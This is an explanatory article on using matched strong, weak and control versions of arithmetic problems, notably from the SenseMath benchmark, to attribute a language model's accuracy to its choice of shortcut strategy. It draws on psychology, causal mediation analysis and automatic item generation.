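# Matched strong, weak and control versions of test problems: attributing a language model's performance to its choice of strategy

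## What strong, weak and control versions of a problem are

The strong, weak and control versions of a test problem differ in how much one particular way of solving it helps. That method works well on the strong version, helps a little on the weak version and is no use on the control version. The test's writer keeps everything else about the three as similar as possible. Researchers use such sets to find out how a large language model (a program, such as GPT-4o, that learns from a huge body of text and writes answers to questions) reached its answers, because they can learn very little about this from its score alone.

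Suppose a model gets 90% of one batch of multiplications right and 70% of another, and the first batch is full of numbers just under 100. The model may have used a shortcut that starts from 100, or the first batch may have been easier by any method, with fewer carries or with products that appear more often in the training text. A model that computed every product digit by digit could therefore show the same 20-point gap. Collecting more problems of the same two kinds would not help tell these explanations apart, because the gap should persist under both.

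A pair of problems that differ in little except whether a trick is available can help show whether a model uses the trick. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pair 98 × 14 and 73 × 14. Since 98 is 2 less than 100, the first product is 100 × 14 minus 2 × 14, or 1,400 − 28 = 1,372. No comparable trick helps with 73 × 14, and most people would just multiply it out to get 1,022. With long multiplication, each problem takes four single-digit products and one addition (392 + 980 for 98 × 14, 292 + 730 for 73 × 14), and both additions carry in the same two columns. Someone who knew only long multiplication should therefore find them about equally hard. If a model still does better on 98 × 14, and the same pattern holds across many such pairs, the most likely reason is that it used the trick.

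A *strategy* is a describable, recognisable way of solving a problem, such as rewriting 98 as 100 − 2. A *shortcut* is a strategy that uses the structure of a problem to avoid most of the standard computation. Shortcuts in this sense are legitimate, and the 100 − 2 rewrite is also exact. In machine learning, the word often refers instead to a superficial cue that happens to give right answers on the test. A shortcut must also save substantial work, so Zhuang and colleagues would not count rounding 5,374 × 2,169 to 5,400 × 2,200, which still leaves a multi-digit multiplication.

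So 98 × 14 is a *strong version* and 73 × 14 is its *control version*. A *weak version*, where the shortcut helps only in part, could be 93 × 14. Starting from 1,400 still helps, but one then has to work out 7 × 14 and subtract it. "Control" here means a comparison condition, as in an experiment, not keeping a model under control. An *item* is a single problem, and the matched versions made from one template form an *item family*.

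A *confound* is anything other than the strategy that differs between versions and could produce the same difference in scores, such as fewer carries in the strong version. A *prompt condition* is the instruction that goes with the problem. Giving a model the same item under two instructions keeps the problem fixed while changing how likely the model is to use the shortcut.

### SenseMath in outline

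SenseMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) released in April 2026, has all three versions. It is meant to test number sense, a term from mathematics education for the ability to see structure in numbers and choose a method that suits it. The benchmark was designed with tutoring in mind. A calculator can work out 98 × 14, but a tutor also has to know whether a shortcut applies.

The shortcuts fall into eight categories. Most rely on features of the problem itself: using an identity near a round number, rounding factors to a power of ten or to easier numbers, spotting that two terms nearly cancel, or comparing fractions and percentages with a familiar value such as 1/2. One category covers equations with a blank to fill in. Another uses the multiple-choice format, for instance by ruling out every option with the wrong last digit.

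*SenseMath* has 50 templates for each of eight categories. Each template is filled at four digit lengths (2, 4, 8 and 16), with three versions at each length, which gives 8 × 50 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 items. Counting a template at one digit length as a family gives 1,600 families, the figure on the project page (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Digit length varies because longer numbers make ordinary computation harder but leave the shortcut about as easy as before. For example, one can compare 10/11 with 11/12 by seeing how far each falls short of 1. The same method works just as well for 1110/1111 and 1111/1112, where cross-multiplying is laborious.

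Four of the two-digit pairs that Zhuang and colleagues print as examples look like this:

| Shortcut | Strong version | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Identity near a round number | 98 × 34 | 47 × 40 |
| Near-cancellation | 71 + 28 − 27 | 71 + 28 − 118 |
| Rearranging an equation | 23 + 22 = ? + 18 | 20 + 93 + ? = 59 + 49 |
| Eliminating options | 70 × 16 (only one option ends in 0) | 33 × 87 (no option stands out) |

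The authors say the matching allows "causal attribution of performance differences to strategy selection" and rules out underlying difficulty as the cause. This strong claim depends on how well the versions are matched, and the printed pairs are slightly uneven. In the multiplication pair both numbers change, and the control's 40 ends in a zero, so long multiplication takes two single-digit products, compared with four for 98 × 34. This makes the control easier and would make the shortcut look less useful than it is. The equation pair has the opposite bias. Its control has an extra number to handle and a negative answer, so a model that used no shortcuts might well do worse on it. Two examples can't establish how well the other families are matched, but they show how easily a confound can get in even when the authors set out to exclude it.

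The models received every item under three prompts. The *neutral prompt* (the paper's label is CoT, for "chain of thought") requires step-by-step reasoning and neither suggests nor forbids a shortcut. The *shortcut prompt* (NS, for "number sense") encourages easy calculation, intuition and estimation without naming any particular trick. The *computation prompt* (Strict) forbids estimation, rounding and shortcuts and requires every step in full. Roughly, the neutral prompt tests what a model does by default, and the shortcut prompt tests what it can do when encouraged to use shortcuts. The computation prompt is a check, since any effect of shortcuts should shrink when the model stops using them.

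With five models, that makes 4,800 × 3 × 5 = 72,000 responses. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and the older GPT-4o-mini, the 8B and 30B sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. None of them was close to the most capable available even when the paper came out, so SenseMath is worth studying more for its method than for its scores. The shortcut prompt mostly raised accuracy for the more capable models but mostly failed to for the two smallest. SenseMath also includes tasks in which models judge whether a shortcut applies to a problem and write new strong and control pairs.

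### Where the design comes from

Psychologists were sorting problems by which strategy solves them long before language models existed. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people three jars of known size and asked them to measure out a given amount of water. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, describe "set" problems, which can be solved only with a long formula, B − A − 2C, where A, B and C are the jar sizes; "critical" problems, which can be solved with either the formula or a single step; and "extinction" problems, which can be solved only with the single step. Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, list the jars for a version of the task. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 and a target of 100, one needs the formula, 127 − 21 − 3 − 3. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, the formula works, but so does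 15 + 3. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, the formula gives 9, and only 14 − 8 works.

Crooks and McNeil gave 81 students between 0 and 40 set problems before the others. Of those with no practice, 76% used the single-step strategy on both of the first two critical problems, compared with 27% after five set problems and 7% after forty. Since 79 of the 81 students got both problems right, accuracy would not have shown this change, and the researchers could see it only because they classified the solutions. Accuracy can reveal which strategy people used only when the strategies differ in how often they succeed, as on the extinction problem, where success fell from 95% with no practice to 43% after forty set problems.

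The closest precursor to SenseMath is probably a test of whether children understand that subtraction undoes addition. A child who understands this can answer a + b − b without calculating, but still has to work out a + b − c. Gilmore and Bryant (2006), in *Individual differences in children's understanding of inversion and arithmetical skill*, trace the test to a criticism of an earlier task by Jean Piaget, in which a child had to explain how an experimenter had deduced a hidden number of bricks. A child might understand the principle but fail to give the explanation, so later researchers dropped the explanation and compared scores on the two kinds of problem. One of their matched pairs was 14 + 7 − 7 and 9 + 9 − 4, which both equal 14.

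Gilmore (2006) argues in *Investigating children's understanding of inversion using the missing number paradigm* that if the numbers are hard enough that children who calculate will make mistakes, children who do better on the inversion problems than on the controls have used the shortcut. Easy numbers would spoil the test, because a child who calculates perfectly would score no higher by using the shortcut. In an experiment, 51 children of about nine solved 67.5% of the inversion problems and 35.4% of the controls.

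In 13 + ? − 9 = 13, a child could also get the right answer by picking the number that appears only once, without understanding why this works. To check for this, Gilmore included control problems with a repeated number in another experiment, such as 11 + 11 − 7, where that habit gives 7 instead of the correct 15. Only 0.8% of responses to those problems were errors of this kind. This control is a good example to follow because the rival strategy would produce a specific wrong answer that Gilmore could look for.

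Skill at calculating and use of the shortcut don't always go together. In a sample of 68 children, Gilmore and Bryant found a group of 18 who tended to score high on inversion problems but low on both the controls and a general arithmetic test. Performance can also depend on how the problems are presented. *Do children with mathematical learning disabilities use the inversion principle* makes the same comparison with 64 ten-year-olds and reports that the children with disabilities did as well as their peers when the inversion problems were shown as pictures. This change in presentation is rather like changing the prompt in SenseMath.

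*Strategy choice*, meaning which strategy a solver attempts on a given problem, is another idea from research on children. Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, summarise a theory by the psychologist Robert Siegler and colleagues, in which a child recalls an answer when confident enough and otherwise uses a slower strategy, such as counting on fingers. On this view, a solver picks a strategy for each problem, which is a reason to write many families and not to expect a single answer about whether a model "has" a shortcut.

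Researchers in language processing have used similar comparisons to catch bad strategies. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied programs that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. They suspected, among other things, that the programs answered yes whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. If the second sentence is "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right answer when the first is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge". Their test set, HANS, covers three such rules. Each rule has five templates where it works and five where it fails, with 1,000 sentence pairs per template. Four programs, including the then state-of-the-art BERT, had nearly perfect accuracy where the rules worked and mostly below 10% where they failed.

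Guessing on HANS would have scored 50%. Difficulty alone should push scores down towards 50% and can't easily explain scores far below that, so HANS gives unusually clear evidence of a strategy. We can't expect such clear evidence from SenseMath, because its shortcuts are valid and a model can still fall back on ordinary computation to get a control version right.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did not tie their test to one strategy. Experts made small edits to test items from ten existing datasets, usually changing the right answer. For example, a caption about two dogs might become one about two cats, which makes it false of the picture. Two items that differ by the smallest edit that changes the property under test form a *minimal pair*. Gardner and colleagues counted a model as consistent only if it got every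 item in a contrast set right, and they found performance as much as 25% lower than on the original tests. They also warn that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", meaning that they can show that a model has not learned the right distinction, but not that it has. Because the test doesn't target a particular strategy, failure also doesn't show what the model did instead.

A year before SenseMath, a small study by Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, gave three language models equivalence problems from the psychologist Marci DeCaro's work with students. It examined "mental set", the habit that Luchins's jars produce. The problem 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ? serves as a strong version, because one can cancel the sevens and add 5 + 9. The problem 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? serves as a control, because nothing cancels and one has to add up the left side and subtract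 3.

There were six problems of each kind, which is far too few, because each problem accounts for almost 17 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 0.83 on the complex problems and 0.66 on the shortcut ones, a difference of one problem (five right versus four). A model with a true accuracy of 75% on both kinds would show a gap of at least one problem, in either direction, nearly three-quarters of the time.

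The printed answer key is also wrong on three of the twelve items. It gives 11 for 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?, where the answer is 14. It gives 15 for both 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6 and 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, where the answers are 16 and 19. If Haq and colleagues scored the responses with that key, a model that got everything right would have received five out of six on the complex problems and four out of six on the shortcut problems. Those are exactly GPT-4o's scores, so its apparent weakness on shortcut problems may be due entirely to errors in the key. SenseMath has 400 strong items at each digit length, so one wrong entry in its key would change a score by a quarter of a percentage point.

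## Deciding which causal claim the comparison will test

Suppose a model scores 80% on the strong versions of a set of problems and 61% on the controls, and someone concludes that the 19-point gap is due to strategy. That conclusion could mean several things, each of which needs its own comparison. The model may have done better because a shortcut was available, because it chose the shortcut more often, or because the shortcut worked more often when the model tried it. If the test included a shortcut prompt, the prompt may also have helped.

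| Claim | What it says | Comparison that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model scores higher when the problem allows the shortcut | Strong and control versions under the same prompt |
| Choice | The model scores higher because it changes strategy when the shortcut is available | One version, solved with the strategies the model picks there and then with those it picks on the other version |
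| Execution | The shortcut succeeds more often on strong versions when the model tries it | Shortcut attempts on strong and control versions of the same families |
| Prompt | Encouraging shortcuts raises accuracy where a shortcut exists | The same items under the neutral and shortcut prompts, minus the change on controls |

Zhuang and colleagues attribute gaps between versions to "strategy selection", which sounds like a claim about choice, but in an appendix they explain the effect of their shortcut prompt by execution. They say models try shortcuts about equally often on strong and control items, and the shortcuts succeed only where they are valid. With four-digit numbers under that prompt, Qwen3-8B used a shortcut on 86% of strong items and 88% of control items, but scored 72% on the strong items and 53% on the control items. More frequent shortcut use therefore can't explain the 19-point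 gap.

How often solvers use a strategy can also be a poor guide to how much it helps. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, extracted strategies from human and model solutions to hard competition problems, then gave two small models one strategy at a time as a hint. The most common strategies did not necessarily make the best hints. They call a strategy "executable" if the hint makes a right answer more likely, whether or not the model follows it, so calling a strategy executable is a claim about a prompt in the table's terms.

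### Potential outcomes

A *potential outcome* is what would happen to someone or something under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurs. A person with a headache has one potential outcome with a pill and another without it, and nobody can observe both for the same headache.

Here the condition has two parts, the version and the strategy. For each item family, let Y(v, s) be 1 if the model would answer version v correctly using strategy s, and 0 otherwise. If its answers vary from run to run, Y is the probability of a correct answer. Let S(v) be the strategy the model would choose on version v if the researcher did not intervene. An ordinary test measures Y(strong, S(strong)) and Y(control, S(control)). Unlike the person with the headache, a model can face both conditions, because a researcher can give it the two versions in separate conversations.

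Testing the availability claim requires only the average difference between those two outcomes, provided the versions differ in nothing else that matters. It doesn't require knowing which strategy the model used. Testing the choice claim requires Y(strong, S(control)), the result on the strong version if the model used the strategy it would have picked on the control. When the model would pick different strategies on the two versions, an ordinary test never shows this result.

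Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, treat this as the basic difficulty in finding out how any treatment works. They call a variable on the path from treatment to outcome a *mediator*, and split the treatment's total effect into an indirect effect, which runs through the mediator, and a direct effect, which covers everything else. If the problem version is the treatment and the strategy is the mediator, the indirect effect is what the model gains by changing strategy, and the direct effect is what it gains from the strong version while keeping the same strategy.

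### Splitting the gap into choice and execution

Let P(s|v) be the share of items of version v on which the model attempts strategy s, and let A(s,v) be its accuracy on those items. Its overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

Acc(v) = Σ P(s|v) · A(s,v), summed over the strategies s.

The following numbers are invented.

| Version | Uses the shortcut | Accuracy when it does | Computes | Accuracy when it does | Overall |
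|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 95% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Control | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% | 61% |

The strong score is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.80, and the control score is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.61.

Demographers have a similar problem with death rates. One country may have a higher rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing such a difference between the two causes, and in 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published versions based on regression. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the methods give identical results when the outcome is yes-or-no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is ordinary linear regression. The language model data meet the first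 two conditions, because the outcome is whether an answer is right and the explanatory variable is which named strategy the model used.

For the problem here, Kitagawa's formulas are:

Choice part = Σ [P(s|strong) − P(s|control)] × [A(s,strong) + A(s,control)] / 2

Execution part = Σ [P(s|strong) + P(s|control)] / 2 × [A(s,strong) − A(s,control)]

The model uses the shortcut 10 percentage points more often on strong items, and the shortcut's accuracy averages 67.5% across the two versions, which adds 6.75 points to the gap. It computes 10 points less often, with an average accuracy of 70%, which subtracts 7 points. Choice therefore contributes −0.25 points. Execution contributes 19.25 points, because the shortcut is 55 points more accurate on strong items and the model uses it 35% of the time on average. Computation is equally accurate on both versions, so it adds nothing to the execution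 part. Choice and execution together sum to the 19-point gap.

The choice part is tiny because of the averaging. At the strong version's accuracies, the extra shortcut use contributes 0.10 × (95 − 70) = 2.5 points. At the control version's accuracies, it contributes 0.10 × (40 − 70) = −3 points. Both figures are correct. The first is what the model's extra shortcut use added on strong items, and the second is what the same extra use would have done to its score on controls. With two strategies, the choice part can never be larger than the difference in shortcut use, which is 10 points here.

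Averaging can also hide very good choices. Imagine a second model that behaves like the first on strong items but never tries the shortcut on controls. It scores 80% on strong items and 70% on controls, and the whole 10-point gap comes from using the shortcut only where it works. But the formula also requires the shortcut's accuracy on controls, which this model never tried. If we use the first model's 40%, the choice part comes out at −1 point and the execution part at 11. Using the strong version's accuracies to calculate the choice part gives the sensible answer, 0.40 × (95 − 70) = 10 points. Anyone making a claim about choice should therefore decide in advance which version's accuracies to use.

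### When the strong version is also easier to compute

Suppose the strong items in the first example also need fewer carries, so that computation succeeds on 80% of them instead of 70%. The strong score rises to 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 86%, and the gap grows to 25 points. The choice part is −0.75 points and the execution part is 25.75. Of the execution part, 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 points come from easier computation rather than from the shortcut.

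If a model never used a shortcut but computed 80% of strong items and 61% of controls correctly, its choice part would be zero and its execution part would be 19 points, almost the same as in the first example. So a large execution part is evidence of shortcut use only if computation is about equally accurate on the two versions.

A finer split separates out the raw difficulty. Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, explain a four-way method by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and apply it to exercise and Parkinson's disease. With computation as the baseline strategy, it gives these results for the invented examples, in percentage points:

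| Part of the gap | Computation equally hard | Computation easier on strong |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect: the gap if the model always computed | 0 | 10 |
| Reference interaction: the shortcut's extra benefit on strong items, at the control's rate of use | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Mediated interaction: the same extra benefit, on the additional shortcut uses | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Pure indirect effect: the additional shortcut uses, at their control value | −3 | −3 |
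| Total | 19 | 25 |

The "extra benefit" is how much better the shortcut does than computation on strong items, minus the same difference on controls. In the first column it is 25 − (−30) = 55 points. Multiplying this by the 30% rate of shortcut use on controls gives 16.5 points, and multiplying it by the 10-point rise in use gives 5.5 points.

The first row is probably the most useful for a benchmark. In the original example, the whole gap would disappear if the model always computed, so it makes sense to attribute the gap to the shortcut, even though choosing the shortcut more often contributed almost nothing. In the altered example, 10 of the 25 points would remain. A researcher can try to measure this remainder directly by instructing the model to compute, as SenseMath's computation prompt does.

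### Why the version is not an instrument for strategy use

The version can be treated as a random push towards the shortcut only if it affects performance solely by changing whether the model takes the shortcut. *Identifying culture as cause* explains the idea with a pill for headaches. Researchers can't make people take the pill, but they can send reminders to a random half of them. If a reminder affects headaches only by getting people to take the pill, dividing its effect on headaches by its effect on pill-taking gives an estimate of the pill's effect on those who took it because of the reminder.

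The reminder in this example is an *instrumental variable*. *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* lists three conditions for such a variable: it must change the exposure (here, shortcut use), affect the outcome only through that exposure, and share no causes with the outcome. Researchers call the second condition the *exclusion restriction*.

A strong version breaks the exclusion restriction by design, because it changes whether the shortcut works and may also lead the model to use it more often. A reminder to take a pill would have the same problem if it also changed what was in the pill. In the invented example, dividing the 19-point gap by the 10-point difference in shortcut use would imply that using the shortcut raises accuracy by 190 percentage points, which is impossible.

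*Instrumental Variables* (2014) turns this absurdity into a test. If the assumptions hold and the outcome is right or wrong, the instrument's effect on the outcome can't be larger than its effect on uptake. Here the effects are 19 and 10 points, so the test fails. The same work recommends thinking separately about those who would take the treatment anyway and those who never would. In the example, computed answers are 70% correct with either version. But on families where the model tries the shortcut with either version, accuracy may rise from around 40% to around 95% with no change of strategy. Passing the test would not show that the exclusion restriction holds, since a poorly matched pair could produce a gap of only 8 points.

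Changing the prompt is a better candidate, because it leaves the problem and the value of the shortcut unchanged. The prompt can still affect accuracy in ways other than changing the model's strategy. SenseMath's shortcut prompt also includes a request for "brief reasoning", and Zhuang and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens (word fragments). A briefer response is less likely to hit the cap before it reaches an answer.

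There is some evidence of such a side effect. With four-digit numbers, the shortcut prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's shortcut use on strong items from 20% to 68% and its accuracy from 88% to 96%. Treating the prompt as an instrument would imply that using the shortcut adds 8/48, or about 17 points. But on controls, where no shortcut should work, the prompt also raised shortcut use from 1% to 70% and accuracy from 76% to 83%. Either the prompt helps in some other way or the controls allow shortcuts after all. Averaged over the four digit lengths, this model gained about 9 points on both strong items and controls, so the prompt clearly helped it, but there was no sign that it helped more where a shortcut was available.

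### What a claim about choice needs

The decomposition holds exactly as arithmetic, but its parts are causal effects only under further assumptions. Imai and colleagues call the most important one *sequential ignorability*. Here it means that among items of the same version with the same measured features, the strategy the model picks is unrelated to how well it would do with either strategy.

This could easily be false. Suppose that, by either method, the model is 95% accurate on 40 of 100 strong items because their numbers are easy, and 70% accurate on the other 60. If it uses the shortcut on exactly the 40 easy items, the strong row of the invented table comes out the same, although the choice of method made no difference to any item. The control row could arise in the same way if, by either method, the model is 40% accurate on 30 items with awkward numbers and 70% accurate on the other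 70. The 19-point gap would then remain even if the model used computation on every item, and the equal 70% accuracies for computation would be misleading.

Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, found an example of this in US survey data. In an earlier analysis, the gap in self-reported health between black and white men had vanished after controlling for scores on an armed forces test, which suggested that better education could close it. But childhood poverty can affect both test scores and adult health, and Jackson and VanderWeele estimated that equalising childhood circumstances alone would also remove the health gap. The earlier result was better supported for wages, where they estimated that equalising test scores would remove 66% of the gap, compared with 26% for childhood circumstances. The corresponding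 step for a benchmark is to record features such as carries and trailing zeros and compare strategies among items that share them, although unrecorded features can still bias the result.

Varying the version doesn't solve this problem, because the model still picks its own strategy. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) warn in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments* that measuring a mediator without assigning it "breaks" the experimental design. Imai and colleagues show that when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no, an experiment that randomises only the treatment can never establish even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

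Matched families do a little better than that, because a researcher can see which strategy the model used on each version. If the model's behaviour is repeatable, only families where its strategy changes can contribute to the choice effect, so the effect can be no larger than the share of such families. A researcher can't work out this share from the overall rates alone. If the model uses the shortcut on 40% of one version's problems and 30% of the other's, its strategy could change in anywhere from 10% to 70% of families.

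It is also not enough to show that a prompt increases shortcut use and, separately, that shortcuts increase accuracy on average, because the prompt may cause the model to use the shortcut only where it does harm. Suppose that using the shortcut turns a wrong answer into a right one in 70 of 100 families and a right answer into a wrong one in the other 30. Shortcuts then raise accuracy by 40 points on average. If the prompt causes the model to switch to the shortcut only in those 30 families, it raises shortcut use by 30 points and, through this switch, lowers accuracy by 30 points.

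Imai and colleagues propose several designs that also manipulate the mediator. In their *parallel design*, one experiment randomises only the treatment, and another randomises both the treatment and the mediator. Calculating the indirect effect from these experiments requires assuming that, for every unit, the mediator has the same effect under both treatments. Matched versions are designed so that the shortcut helps on one version and not on the other, which violates that assumption.

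Their *crossover design* fits much better. A researcher would give the model the control version, note its strategy, and then give it the strong version with an instruction to use the same strategy. If the accuracies in the invented table hold for every item, the model would score 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 70 = 77.5% on the strong versions, compared with 80% when it chooses freely, so the choice effect on strong versions is 2.5 points. In the other direction, the model would score 58% on the controls instead of 61%, an effect of −3 points.

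This design assumes that the first trial does not affect the second. People often repeat a method that has just worked, as they did in Luchins's water jar experiments, but a model that gets each item in a new conversation carries nothing over. The design also assumes that a strategy works as well when the model is told to use it as when the model chooses it. This is harder to defend, because an instruction may also change how long the response is or how carefully the model checks it, and the model may not follow the instruction.

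Another option is to encourage a strategy without requiring it. The encouragement must affect accuracy only through the strategy, and it must never push the model away from that strategy, for example by making it compute where it would otherwise have used the shortcut. Even if both conditions hold, the result applies only to families where the encouragement changes the model's strategy.

Another way to support a claim about choice is to measure separately how well the model would do with the strategy it neglects. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The lengths showed how often a model would have been right by comparing its own numbers. By that measure Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did better than much larger models, yet they did worse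 on the direct questions, where they often followed cues such as which river the question named first. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models do better because they choose more sensibly between using their knowledge and following such cues.

This is better evidence about choice than a gap in accuracy alone, because it makes lack of knowledge an unlikely explanation. It still depends on the models having the same numbers available when they answer the direct question, but Lehmann and colleagues found that different prompts sometimes produced different numbers. They balanced the test items for the cues they measured, but acknowledge that other cues could bias the results. They also describe their analysis of when models switch strategies as descriptive, not causal.

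## Writing matched versions of a problem

The comparisons described so far need families of items that differ in whether a shortcut works and in as little else as possible. A benchmark may need thousands of items, so researchers usually write a program to produce them. Test designers call this *automatic item generation*. *Automated Item Generation* (Gierl and Lai, 2025) divides the work into three steps: someone writes a template, or "item model", that marks which parts of a problem can change, then decides what may go into each part, and a program fills the parts in. One template can produce hundreds or thousands of items.

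### Radicals and incidentals

Test designers distinguish between *radicals*, features that change how hard an item is, and *incidentals*, features that don't. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* gives the example of a memory test in which people memorise lists of numbers. The length of the numbers is a radical, because 135, 957, 641 is harder to remember than 46, 73, 91. The exact numbers are incidentals, although the designer may have to leave out easy ones such as 11 or 222.

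In these terms, matching assumes that a strong version and its control differ in only one radical, whether the shortcut works. Digit length is also a radical, but SenseMath is meant to hold it constant within a family. Zhuang and colleagues say that the versions in a family "differ only in their numerical instantiation". In arithmetic this often isn't enough, because changing the numbers can also change other radicals, such as the carries, the trailing zeros and the sign of the answer.

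Designers can be wrong about which features are incidental. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, wrote 48 templates for picture-based maths problems and tried out 612 items in Luxembourg's national school tests. They expected the setting, such as which objects the picture showed, to make no difference to difficulty. Among the number problems, it changed the difficulty for 6 of 7 templates in Grade 1, 7 of 8 in Grade 3 and 2 of 8 in Grade 5. In one Grade 1 template, difficulty also depended on whether the difference in a calculation was even or odd, an effect they had not planned.

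Carrying made a difference in a Grade 3 template but had no significant effect in a Grade 5 one, probably because older children have had more practice. A feature can therefore be a radical for one solver and an incidental for another. The same could easily be true of small and large language models, and a pair well matched for one model would then be badly matched for the other.

Even with good generators, the planned features of a problem don't fully predict its difficulty. Sun, Liu and Luo (2019), in *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*, gave 92 generated problems to 466 students and found that the planned features explained 77% of the variation in difficulty. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between predicted and measured difficulty for various other generators, or 79% to 92% of the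 variation explained. The unexplained variation does little harm if it is random, because it makes some strong versions harder and others easier, and this mostly averages out over many families. It does much more harm if it is correlated with the version, for example if controls tend to have longer numbers.

### From a strategy to a set of versions

A designer should start by stating the strategy as a condition that a program can check. "One factor is close to a round number" is too vague, since every two-digit number is within 5 of a multiple of ten. The strong version could require one factor to be 97, 98 or 99, the weak version 92, 93 or 94, and the control any number from 25 to 75 that passes some further tests.

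Next, the designer fixes everything that the versions will share: the wording, the length of the numbers, the answer format and, if possible, all but one of the numbers. If 98 × 14 becomes 73 × 14, for example, only one factor has changed. Benchmarks with other aims can change more at once. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites engineering problems into three variants, one of which changes both the context and the numbers. This is a reasonable test of whether a model copes with changes, but a lower score doesn't show which change caused it.

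The answer format should depend on the strategy being tested. For exact shortcuts, asking for the number itself is safest, because a model then can't use multiple-choice options to find the answer. A test of estimation needs either options or some tolerance for error, because an estimate rarely gives the exact answer.

The program can then generate candidates and discard the ones that fail, a method called *rejection sampling*. Suppose it needs a control for 98 × 34. Long multiplication takes four single-digit products and has four carries: one in 98 × 4, one in 98 × 3, and two when adding 392 and 2,940. Of the numbers from 25 to 75, only 59, 65 and 66 produce carries at the same four points when multiplied by 34.

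Unfortunately, all three have easy routes of their own:

- 59 × 34 is 60 × 34 minus 34.
- 65 × 34 is the same as 130 × 17, so one can work out 13 × 17 and add a zero.
- 66 and 34 are both 16 away from 50, so their product is 50² − 16², or 2,500 − 256.

The program should drop this family and try another second factor. With 14, the numbers that carry at the same points as 98 are 73 and 74. Both are just below 75, so one could subtract 28 or 14 from 75 × 14, but 75 × 14 itself takes some working out. That makes 73 × 14 a reasonable, though imperfect, control.

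Looking for other shortcuts is the hardest part, because nobody can list them all. A practical approach is to write a test for each known shortcut, run every test on every control, and reject a control if any shortcut saves much work. The strong version needs the same tests, because if it has a second shortcut that the control lacks, either shortcut could explain a gap in accuracy.

Multiple-choice options need a separate check. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give models the options without the question. In one of their examples, a model could pick "soda can" because it is the only drink listed, or because it noticed that the other options don't belong in the recycling and guessed the question. Balepur and colleagues count only the first case as a flaw, so they also ask the models to guess the question, and they flag an item only if the answer is right and the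 guess is wrong.

For arithmetic, a simpler check is usually enough, because a model can rarely tell from four numbers which multiplication they came from. Models that see only the options should score about 25%. With 400 controls, a score much above 30% would be hard to explain by chance.

A pair can pass these tests without being fully matched. People may notice faults that the program missed, and 98 may appear more often than 73 in a model's training data.

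### SenseMath's generation rules

SenseMath has a separate Python generator for each of its eight categories. Each generator uses rejection sampling and computes answers with exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic is particularly important for the longest items, because the product of two 16-digit numbers can have 32 digits, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16.

The numbers in a control must be "hard", meaning that their last two digits lie between 25 and 75 and they are neither multiples of 10 nor close to a round number. At most 46 two-digit numbers qualify. They are all smaller than a factor near 100, and multiplying by them tends to involve fewer carries. When multiplied by 34, 43 of the 46 produce fewer carries than 98 does. So these controls should be easier to compute, which biases the comparison against the shortcut, as with 47 × 40.

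A rule about the last two digits is much less effective for longer numbers. The number 9,973 ends in 73 but is only 27 below 10,000. Whether it counts as "close to a round number" depends on the program's cutoff, which Zhuang and colleagues don't give. A cutoff proportional to the number's size, such as 1%, would work for numbers of any length.

In the arithmetic categories, the wrong options must share the last half of their digits with the right answer, so that a model can't rule them out by their final digits. In the fraction categories, they must be within 0.1 of the right answer. The category that tests ruling out options has to be an exception, at least for its strong versions, because its shortcut often relies on final digits.

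This rule can also make an estimation shortcut fail unless the options are far enough apart. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of 248 × 4,012, which can be rounded to 250 × 4,000, or 1,000,000. The exact answer is 994,976, which is 5,024 below the estimate. A wrong option of 1,004,976 would satisfy the rule, since it also ends in 976, but it is only 4,976 above the estimate. A model that estimated well and picked the nearest option would therefore get the problem wrong. To prevent this, any wrong option on the same side of the right answer as the estimate has to be more than twice as far from the right answer as the estimate is.

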